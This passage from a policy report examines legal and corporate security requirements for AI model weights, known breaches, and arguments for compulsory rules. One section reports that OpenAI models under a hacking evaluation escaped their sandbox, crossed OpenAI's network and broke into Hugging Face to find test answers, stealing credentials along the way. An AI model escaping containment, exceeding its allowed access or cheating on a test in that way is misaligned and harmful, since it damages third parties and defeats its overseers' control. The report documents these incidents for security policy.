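Of these jurisdictions, only the EU has a general duty to meet a security standard. Article 55 of its AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for violating it since August 2026.

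"Adequate" is vague, so most developers look to the Code of Practice that independent experts drew up for the Commission and published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duties relevant here. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

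Under the Code, each company writes a "Security Goal" that states which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". This list does not name foreign intelligence services. A company must include one if it expects it to attack, but the company makes the first judgement about what to expect. The March 2025 draft was more specific. It required at least RAND's SL3 and work towards higher levels, but the final text dropped the reference to RAND.

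The Code is firmer about methods. Signatories keep track of every copy of unreleased weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and run background checks on people who could access them. They also test their defences with simulated attacks. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. As under the Diffusion Rule, a model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

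The reporting rule in the EU's Code of Practice is much better suited to espionage than California's. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of it, even if nobody was injured. But a company can only report breaches it notices, and state intruders often go unnoticed for years.

The EU's penalties are large enough to influence a big developer. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of €600 million. But the Commission has had this power for only four months, and it would have to show that the company's protection was inadequate. A successful theft by a strong state might not prove this, because the company could argue that its defences were adequate against every attacker it could reasonably have expected.

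In Announcement No. 48, of October 2026, China proposed limits on exporting its own developers' model weights, a kind of control that the United States has just abandoned. The limits would not stop a Chinese company or spy from taking an American model, but they suggest that Beijing, too, has begun to see weights as worth keeping in the country.

Many of the best-known Chinese models are free to download, so whether such limits cover published weights will matter more in China than it did in the United States. If Beijing exempted published weights, as BIS did, the limits would not apply to those models. If it restricted publication, foreign companies that build on Chinese models could lose access to new versions.

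### What the companies promise

SB 53 and the EU Code both rely on documents that companies write for themselves, so much of what the law requires depends on how the companies word them. The five leading American developers published or revised their frameworks during 2025, and these frameworks differ considerably in which attackers they mention.

| Company and document | Attackers included | Attackers excluded or not named |
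|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), ASL-3 standard | Criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, and states that attack many targets indiscriminately | States that target the company specifically; insiders with advanced access to the weights |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No particular class: the framework lists controls for models with "High" abilities | States are neither included nor excluded |
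| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Depends on the model: RAND's SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for models that could automate AI research | RAND's OC5, the top-priority operations of the strongest states |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | "Hacking or exfiltration" in general | States are neither included nor excluded |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A "motivated non-state actor" | States |

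Of the five companies' documents, only Google DeepMind's includes plans for a standard operation by a leading cyber power. The plan applies only once a model reaches a level of ability that the company defines and tests for, and Google presents its security levels partly as recommendations for the whole industry. DeepMind reasons that protecting one company's model helps much less if a thief can take a similar one from a competitor. This is true of theft in general, but each company can also use it as an excuse to wait for the others.

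Anthropic is the most explicit about what its policy leaves out, which makes the policy easier to criticise than OpenAI's, though OpenAI's could be stronger or weaker in practice. Anthropic also narrowed the group of insiders covered by its ASL-3 standard at a convenient time, in May 2025, about a week before it announced that the standard was in effect. The change left out people who already had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, and these are the employees a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit. In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy, separating what it would do on its own from what it thought all developers ought to do together.

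Meta promises to protect its most dangerous category of model against theft only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition that the others leave unstated. RAND expected SL4 to reduce a developer's productivity considerably, and a company could call almost any such loss impracticable.

OpenAI's framework provides for regular audits by outside security firms but does not specify what kind of attacker its controls should stop. Auditors can therefore confirm that the listed controls exist, but they have no benchmark for judging whether those controls are enough.

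The companies' promises and the EU Code cover about the same threats. Both clearly cover criminals and ordinary insiders, and both leave defence against a targeted attack by a state to the company's discretion. Security reviews reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026. A developer at SL3 could plausibly satisfy California's law and its own published policy, and argue that it satisfied the EU Code, while remaining vulnerable to the foreign intelligence services that these measures are meant to keep out.

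### How far outsiders can check the promises

The most detailed review of these documents comes from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. In it, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover all catastrophic risks, and protection against theft is one part of the risk treatment category.

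Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the youth of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores. On risk treatment alone, the median was 21%, and the best available practice would have scored 54%.

These scores are poor evidence of how hard it would be to steal a given company's weights, because they measure what companies wrote down. A developer with careless staff and a thorough document would outscore one with excellent security and a short document. Choosing and weighting the criteria also involves judgement, and nuclear power is a demanding comparison for an industry that has had such frameworks for only a few years.

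They are better evidence of whether anyone could hold the company to its commitments. Stelling and colleagues would like each framework to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection, so that the company must have the protection in place before a model reaches the danger threshold. Google DeepMind does this by linking model abilities to RAND security levels. More often, the reviewers found important decisions qualified by phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", along with promises to develop protections later. Some companies measured their risk against competitors' practices, which could let standards fall across the industry.

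Few companies had anyone on staff who was independent enough to object. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described that role in detail. Some frameworks had become weaker between versions without a clear explanation. If there is no record of changes, an outsider can't easily tell whether a revision is a sensible correction or a retreat from earlier commitments.

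None of the five frameworks contains evidence that its measures would stop the attackers it names. The companies could provide some evidence without helping a thief by publishing who tested their defences, how long the testers had, what access they started with and whether they reached the weights, while keeping the details of any weakness secret. Regulators could see the full results, as the Diffusion Rule would have let BIS see the yearly attestations. Without such disclosure, regulators can learn from a framework what the developer intends to do about spies, but they have to take the developer's word for how well those measures work.

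## What known breaches show about state attackers

Real break-ins provide some of the evidence missing from the companies' frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). No confirmed case has become public since, though intruders have reached other valuable assets.

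| Incident | What the intruder got | Who the intruder was | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips and software | Linwei Ding, an employee | Monitoring of uploads |
| OpenAI's staff forum, early 2023 | Details of how its technology works | Apparently a lone hacker | Access control on the forum |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Complete weights | Unknown, probably an approved researcher | Control over copies already sent out |
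| Microsoft's email service, 2023 | Mail of 22 organisations | A group linked to the Chinese state | Protection of a signing key |
| Microsoft's corporate email, 2023–2024 | Mail of managers and security staff | Russian foreign intelligence | An old account without multifactor authentication |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | A customer's employee | The customer's control of its copy |
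| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model | A small online group that included a contractor | Access control at an outside supplier |
| OpenAI's internal code, July 2026 | Access to the code | Hacktron, a security start-up | Protection of staff accounts |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials | OpenAI's own models, during a test | OpenAI's isolation of the test, then Hugging Face's handling of datasets |

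Only the two Microsoft intrusions have a publicly established link to a state, and no public evidence shows that either was aimed at AI.

### Leaks and break-ins at AI companies

The two best-known leaks of complete weights apparently came from people who had received them legitimately. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA models to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a compressed Mistral model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer. Both companies had shared the weights, so these cases are closer to broken promises than to the theft of a closed model. Customer checks can establish who receives a copy but can't stop the recipient from passing it on.

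A hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology and took details of the technology's design. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the hacker apparently did not get training data, algorithms, results or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, partly because the hacker seemed to have no government ties. The New York Times revealed the breach about 15 months later.

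Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. An intelligence service has more people and more patience than a lone hacker, so it can presumably do anything a lone hacker can.

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on the chat service Discord gained access on the day of the announcement by guessing the model's web address. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group based its guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to Fortune (2026). The group still had access when Bloomberg first reported the breach, though it had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic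 found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems.

Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but the weak point was a supplier. A foreign intelligence service that recruited such a contractor could have used the model in the same way. It probably would not have discussed the access on Discord, so public cases probably over-represent careless or talkative intruders.

None of these intruders is known to have reached the weights of a leading developer's best model, and developers have good reason to protect weights more strictly than a staff forum. The cases are therefore better evidence about the security of research secrets and restricted access than of weights.

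### Linwei Ding and the problem of proving a state's role

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took AI secrets that he apparently meant to use in China. He removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, and prosecutors said he uploaded it to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The 2024 indictment alleges that he avoided detection by pasting text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF and uploading the PDFs. Software that looks for copies of confidential files may not recognise such documents.

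The indictment also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China, which made it look as if he was at work. Building entry logs are of little use if employees scan each other's badges.

This was a theft of insights, because the material contained designs and methods for Google's AI chips and, as Information Age describes, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, to train large models. He also applied for a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

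In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Business Today (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria later set aside the espionage convictions, but not the theft convictions, because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government during the relevant period.

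On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Someone who hopes to build a company on stolen methods might consider a year in prison an acceptable risk.

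The espionage counts failed even though prosecutors had the files, the company's plans and the application to the talent programme. If prosecutors cannot prove a link to a state in a case this well documented, the public record will contain very few confirmed state thefts by insiders, however many occur.

### State intrusions into Microsoft

Microsoft has far more security staff than most AI developers and runs AI models for customers in its data centres, so its losses to state hackers are relevant here. Bengio and colleagues cite an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems as one of the known breaches at leading AI companies.

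In May 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading the email of Microsoft's customers. It had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Such a key produces the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so the group could forge tokens and open mailboxes without a password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the forged tokens open organisations' mailboxes too. The breach affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the export controls on AI chips.

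The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for more detailed logs than most customers had, and its staff had written an alert that flagged the unusual access. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had still not established by then how the group got the key.

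In late 2023, Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into Microsoft's corporate email. Its hackers tried common passwords on many accounts and got into an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. They read the mail of senior managers and security staff for several weeks, then used what they had learned to reach some of Microsoft's source code.

RAND lists multifactor authentication among the basic precautions of SL1. A state that can develop its own zero-day attacks will still use a forgotten test account if that is easier. Expensive protection against states is therefore wasted if the developer neglects basic precautions on any system an intruder could enter first.

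The comparison with AI weights is limited because Microsoft's email service has to accept connections from millions of customers, while a developer can keep weights in a small enclave with few ways in. The intrusions are strong evidence that states can get into a large technology company's network, but much weaker evidence that they could steal the weights from a well-built enclave inside it.

### How little silence proves

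The absence of a confirmed weight theft is reassuring only if a theft would probably have become public. To use invented numbers, suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a leading developer's weights, and an 80% chance that such a theft would stay secret. The lack of a confirmed theft should then lower their 30% estimate only to about 26%.

If there is no public report, either a theft happened and stayed secret (30% × 80% = 24%) or no theft happened (70%). The total probability of no report is therefore 94%. Given no report, the chance that a theft has happened is 24 ÷ 94, or about 26%, which is only four percentage points below the initial estimate of 30%.

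For 80% of thefts to stay secret, no single step needs to be very secretive. If developers notice half of all thefts, and two fifths of those become public, 80% stay secret. If only 20% stayed secret, the same lack of public reports would lower the estimate from 30% to about 8%.

The known cases suggest that many breaches go undetected or undisclosed. OpenAI's forum breach stayed out of the news for more than a year, and Microsoft learned of the Chinese intrusion from a customer. AI developers also have few legal duties to disclose break-ins publicly.

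The behaviour of Chinese AI companies is some evidence against a theft of model weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six of them of large-scale distillation. The companies would have had much less reason to collect a model's outputs if they already had its weights. But an intelligence service might keep a stolen model for its own use.

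### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills with an internal evaluation called ExploitGym and had deliberately reduced their safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model.

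The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they found an unknown flaw in the service, gained higher privileges and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

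According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models then used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploaded data. They collected credentials from that machine and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. A follow-up report in August added that the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets.

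No foreign state was involved, but a state could use the same route. The models crossed the research network of a leading AI developer, and Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The models started inside the network, whereas a foreign hacker would first need a stolen password or a recruited employee to get in.

A weekend would also give a thief enough time to copy out compressed weights under a 10-megabit cap, which would take 28 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

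In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes, and warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had escapes they had not disclosed. By September it was known that models from Google and Meta had also reached real systems during security tests that summer (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*), though some of those incidents may have happened after July.

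### The UK's tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' hacking ability under more controlled conditions. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and counts how often a model can take them over without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a range called The Last Ones. AISI found that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

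That network had weak defences, and its builders had planted a route into it. The next one, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, which makes it a fair stand-in for part of an AI developer.

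| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies with 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

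The result does not carry over directly to a real company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) lists several limits. The network was smaller than a typical company's, and no security team was on duty. A configuration error gave the models access to internal resources that AISI had meant to keep out of reach, though it did not give them login credentials. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that public users face.

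Zero Energy's most serious limit is that it had no security team. A state that wants to copy terabytes of weights has to stay unnoticed for hours or days, and Zero Energy did not test that. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is also hard to reconcile with its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Either the unreleased model did the hardest work in that intrusion, or Hugging Face was an easier target than the simulated network.

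Another evaluation, with results well short of twelve out of twelve, suggests that real products are harder to break. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones and 39% of the "Hard" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% to 17% in each of these groups. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. The labels are a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra did better on "Hard" than on "Medium".

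OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, its highest level. OpenAI reserves this rating for models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI's test provides better evidence of the second ability than of the first.

### What cheap attacks change for a state

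Skilled labour used to be the main cost of a network intrusion. At the median price in the UK test, RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur would pay for nearly six attempts, and the $10 million budget for a standard state operation would pay for almost 60,000. That price covers only the use of the model. AISI has described its ranges as starting after the attacker has gained access to the network, so the price excludes the work of getting in.

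Lack of money rarely held back the strongest states. They gain because each skilled hacker can attack more targets, including suppliers and contractors that were previously not worth the effort.

Low-cost attempts also make a modest success rate more dangerous, because an attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt, Mythos Preview's rate on the easier network, has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But a defender with even a 20% chance of noticing each attempt has an 89% chance of noticing at least one of the ten. The advantage of repeated attempts therefore depends heavily on whether defenders are monitoring the network, a condition the UK tests left out.

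A foreign state would also need a model this capable without the safeguards. It could try to evade OpenAI's customer checks, develop its own model or wait for one it can download. AISI has estimated that downloadable models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, though it warned that they might not match the most recent gains. If the gap stays the same, a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would be free to download by about mid-2027. Customer checks on the most capable hacking models can therefore give defenders extra months, but probably not years.

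Attackers are already using such tools, with less impressive results. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal API resellers. The same kind of trade helps distillers get past customer checks. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. The NCSC's count covers attacks on organisations in general and is least likely to include the most careful state operations.

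### AI on the defenders' side

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts, when the connection between several alerts exposed the break-in. The company then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to establish what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. This took hours instead of the usual days. Speed matters because an intruder can use compromised credentials to get back in until the defender replaces them.

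Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for the work, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran Z.AI's downloadable GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have such a model ready before an incident. Vetted access programmes could solve the same problem if companies join before they need them.

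AI also finds flaws that defenders can fix. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne pointed out in November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. But he still expected a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can learn from a published patch where unpatched machines are vulnerable.

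Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, shares Nevo's view that defenders will be slower than attackers to use AI. An attacker's AI agent can break things without consequences for its owner, but a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server may interrupt a service that thousands of customers rely on. AI developers may be better placed than most companies to adopt AI defences quickly, since they have the strongest models and staff who understand them.

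### The comparison nobody has made

No study compares how often AI developers lose weights or research secrets with and without a particular security requirement. Such a study would be very hard to do because there are only a handful of leading developers, and the main laws apply to nearly all of them, which leaves no comparable group outside the rules.

Thefts should also be rare. Suppose five developers each face a 10% chance of theft a year and a new rule halves that chance. Over ten years, there would be an average of 2.5 thefts instead of five. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that size, even if every theft came to light.

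Most thefts might go undetected, and a rule that reduces theft could increase the number of reported thefts if it also improves detection. For example, if ten thefts occur and developers detect 20% of them, they can report two. If a rule then cuts thefts to six but raises detection to 50%, they can report three. A regulator who judged the rule by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

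AI attackers are cheap enough that researchers could also test defences by experiment. They could build a copy of a developer's network and run the same attacker against it with and without one defence, such as an upload limit or a second approval for access to weights. Fifty runs on each version would cost about $16,800 at the median price in the UK test, although building Zero Energy took five months. With a security team on duty, the experiment could also measure how often defenders notice the intruder before the weights are stolen. Measuring what bribed employees or spies can do would require separate tests with people.

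## Should the requirements be compulsory?

Nobody has measured how much a security rule reduces theft, so the case for making these requirements compulsory depends on argument. It has five premises:

1. Theft would harm the public more than the developer, so developers spend too little on preventing it.
2. Legal requirements would improve security itself, not only the paperwork.
3. Foreign states would not simply switch to another route.
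4. The benefit would outweigh slower research, lost foreign staff and customers, and the advantage that rules give to large companies.
5. The lead that the rules protect lasts long enough to matter.

A premise can hold for one requirement but not another, so a government might make attack tests compulsory and let companies decide whether to adopt stricter identity checks.

### Who bears the cost of a theft

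Gekker and colleagues argue that market forces alone will not lead developers to protect their models against states. Each additional layer of security costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. For illustration, suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and a security measure costing $300 million a year would cut the annual chance of theft from 10% to 5%. The developer would expect to save only $100 million a year, so it has no commercial reason to pay for the measure, even though the total expected saving is $1.1 billion a year.

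One argument against making the requirements compulsory is that developers already have strong reasons to protect weights that cost billions of dollars to develop, because a competitor with a stolen copy could sell the same model for less. This argument works well if the thief is a company, but an intelligence service might use its copy only in secret, in which case the developer would lose no sales. The developer would still have its own copy and might never learn of the theft.

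Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. RAND published its security levels in 2024, so a developer that started then could be at or near SL4 by now. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3. This shortfall is consistent with companies spending too little on security, though the estimate may also have been too optimistic.

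Competition makes the problem worse, because careful developers can fall behind careless ones. A rule that binds every large developer removes this disadvantage at home, though not against foreign competitors. Anthropic (2026) asked for such a rule in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Large developers would have to run a security programme for their weights, training systems and internal processes, and test it regularly against outsiders and insiders. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt, which would close the main gap in California's law.

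Anthropic could do much of what the requirements ask without a law, so its support for making them compulsory is partly a request that its competitors bear the same costs. That doesn't make the argument for compulsion wrong, and the rule would bind Anthropic too.

### Whether rules would improve security

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, grants that regulators often lack the information they need, which can make their rules "both ineffective and burdensome". He thinks AI laws written in 2023 or 2024 would have run a high risk of missing the main dangers. He now considers those dangers clear enough to justify binding rules like those on aircraft safety, including strong security standards for model weights.

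The record in banking supports the sceptics. Fines made banks file many more reports, but the effect on crime is still in doubt. A security law could likewise lead developers to hire people who document controls instead of people who find intruders.

How well compulsory requirements work depends largely on the agency that checks compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. A security standard would likewise depend on someone having time to inspect the developers.

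This problem is easier to solve for AI developers than for banks because there are so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five at the frontier and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, had earlier recommended a staff of 184. The proposed budget is small compared with the value of the models, although it would also have to fund CAISI's many other duties.

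Regulators can also ask for results instead of documents. Gekker and colleagues want standards to specify measurable properties, such as how quickly a monitoring system must detect an intruder and how many false alarms it may raise. Anthropic's proposal would make attack tests compulsory, but developers would tell the government only which categories of weakness were found and how far repairs had progressed. They should also tell the regulator whether the testers reached the weights.

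The protection needed for SL5 doesn't exist yet, and Gekker and colleagues expect it to take at least five years. A legal duty to reach SL5 next year would therefore lead developers to make false claims or force them to shut down. A duty to meet SL3 now and SL4 by a fixed date is more realistic, provided the law requires the measures on RAND's lists rather than a guarantee about which attackers they would stop.

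### Whether attackers would switch routes

Chinese companies have already switched routes around American export controls at least twice. The controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China in 2022 and 2023, but *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that Chinese companies could still rent large clusters from cloud providers. According to Fist and colleagues, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips through cloud services in Thailand. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei described distillation as another way to "partially evade chip bans".

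The effect of an attacker switching routes depends on how much its chances improve on the other routes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state has three independent routes to a model, with success chances of 30%, 20% and 10%. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is also about 50%.

| Illustration | First route | Second route | Third route | Chance that at least one succeeds |
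|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new requirement | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| A requirement halves the first | 15% | 20% | 10% | 39% |
| Effort then shifts to the second | 15% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| Requirements halve all three, with no shift | 15% | 10% | 5% | 27% |

Switching to the second route cancels about 70% of the benefit of the single requirement. It would cancel all of the benefit only if the chance of success on that route rose to about 34%. The claim that spies will "just find another way" therefore holds only if the other way is nearly as good and the spies had not already been trying hard to use it.

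The strongest states may have the least to gain from switching. An intelligence service that already tries every route as hard as it usefully can has little effort to redirect, so the 39% figure better describes its case. A company that has only used distillation, because it was cheap, has more room to switch, but it may lack the skills for the other routes and need a state's help.

The illustration also treats every success as equal. A state that gives up on stealing weights and distils the model instead gets an imitation, so the defender has gained something even if the distillation succeeds. The reverse switch is more worrying. If better customer checks made distillation too hard, a state that had been content to distil might try to steal the weights of a developer at SL3.

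### The Senate proposal of 2024

Attackers can switch routes, so it makes sense to cover several at once. In December 2024, five senators proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would do this through a single office. The sponsors were Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have written KYC standards for companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power to foreign customers. Sellers would have had to record each customer's name and beneficial owners, and where the customer would use the product. They would also have had to report customers or transactions that could threaten national security.

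Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to follow cybersecurity standards for their weights "and other sensitive information". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have developed or chosen these standards with help from the NSA, and the new office could have checked whether developers followed them. Fines for breaking the rules could have reached $1 million a day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

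If the two duties were combined, the office could respond to a developer's report of theft by asking cloud companies to look for new customers who suddenly wanted enough chips to run a large model. It could also notice when tighter rules on one route had increased activity on another.

The bill had four important gaps:

- It did not require developers to check customers who used their models through an API, so it would have done little against distillation.
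- The customer checks applied only to "foreign persons". A shell company in Delaware counted as American, whoever owned it.
- The definition of a covered model included only those "accessible to users in the United States". A developer could have argued that a model it had never released was exempt.
- The customer standards had a one-year deadline, but the security standards had none.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the bill as the first federal proposal for robust oversight of frontier AI. The bill's sponsors were concerned less with theft than with models that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the office could have blocked the release of such models. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct.

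Some newer bills would mainly require developers to share information. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These reports would help a government see how much security is needed, but would not by themselves improve security.

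### Costs to research, customers and competition

Security standards would take up researchers' time and reduce their privacy. Gekker and colleagues write that investigators vetting people to government standards may examine their debts, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and mental health treatment, and may use a polygraph. They recommend adapting parts of this system for AI developers, but warn that excessive restrictions can slow research and drive away talented people. Foreign researchers would probably find it hardest to pass, and frontier developers employ many of them.

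A narrower rule would reduce this burden. Few people need to be able to copy a model's weights, so the strictest vetting could apply only to them. Research secrets are harder to protect this way, and it would be hard to justify a law that required all research to meet the highest levels of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe.

Customer checks have different drawbacks. Allison and Triolo, both technology policy consultants, note that industry opposition stalled the first attempt to write cloud KYC rules early in the Biden administration. Cloud companies feared a heavy compliance burden, and customers themselves would have supplied much of the information the government wanted. Allison and Triolo expected European privacy activists to use the rules as another argument against sending data to the United States.

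Allied governments also worried about depending on American cloud companies that the US government could order to cut off a customer. A group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the checks could expose trade secrets and "reinforce American dominance". If foreign customers moved to other providers, American companies would lose business and the US government would no longer be able to see what those customers were doing.

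Allison and Triolo suggest a system in which developers report large training runs to their own governments, which then share selected information with one another. American cloud companies would confirm only that a customer had reported. This should be more acceptable to allies, but it wouldn't work for a company whose government wanted it to evade the rules.

Fixed costs also favour large companies. A security programme that costs $200 million a year would take 40% of the revenue of a developer with $500 million in sales, but only 0.4% for one with $50 billion. The 2024 bill's sponsors said that new rules should not keep out new companies, yet their bill set its threshold by computing power rather than company size.

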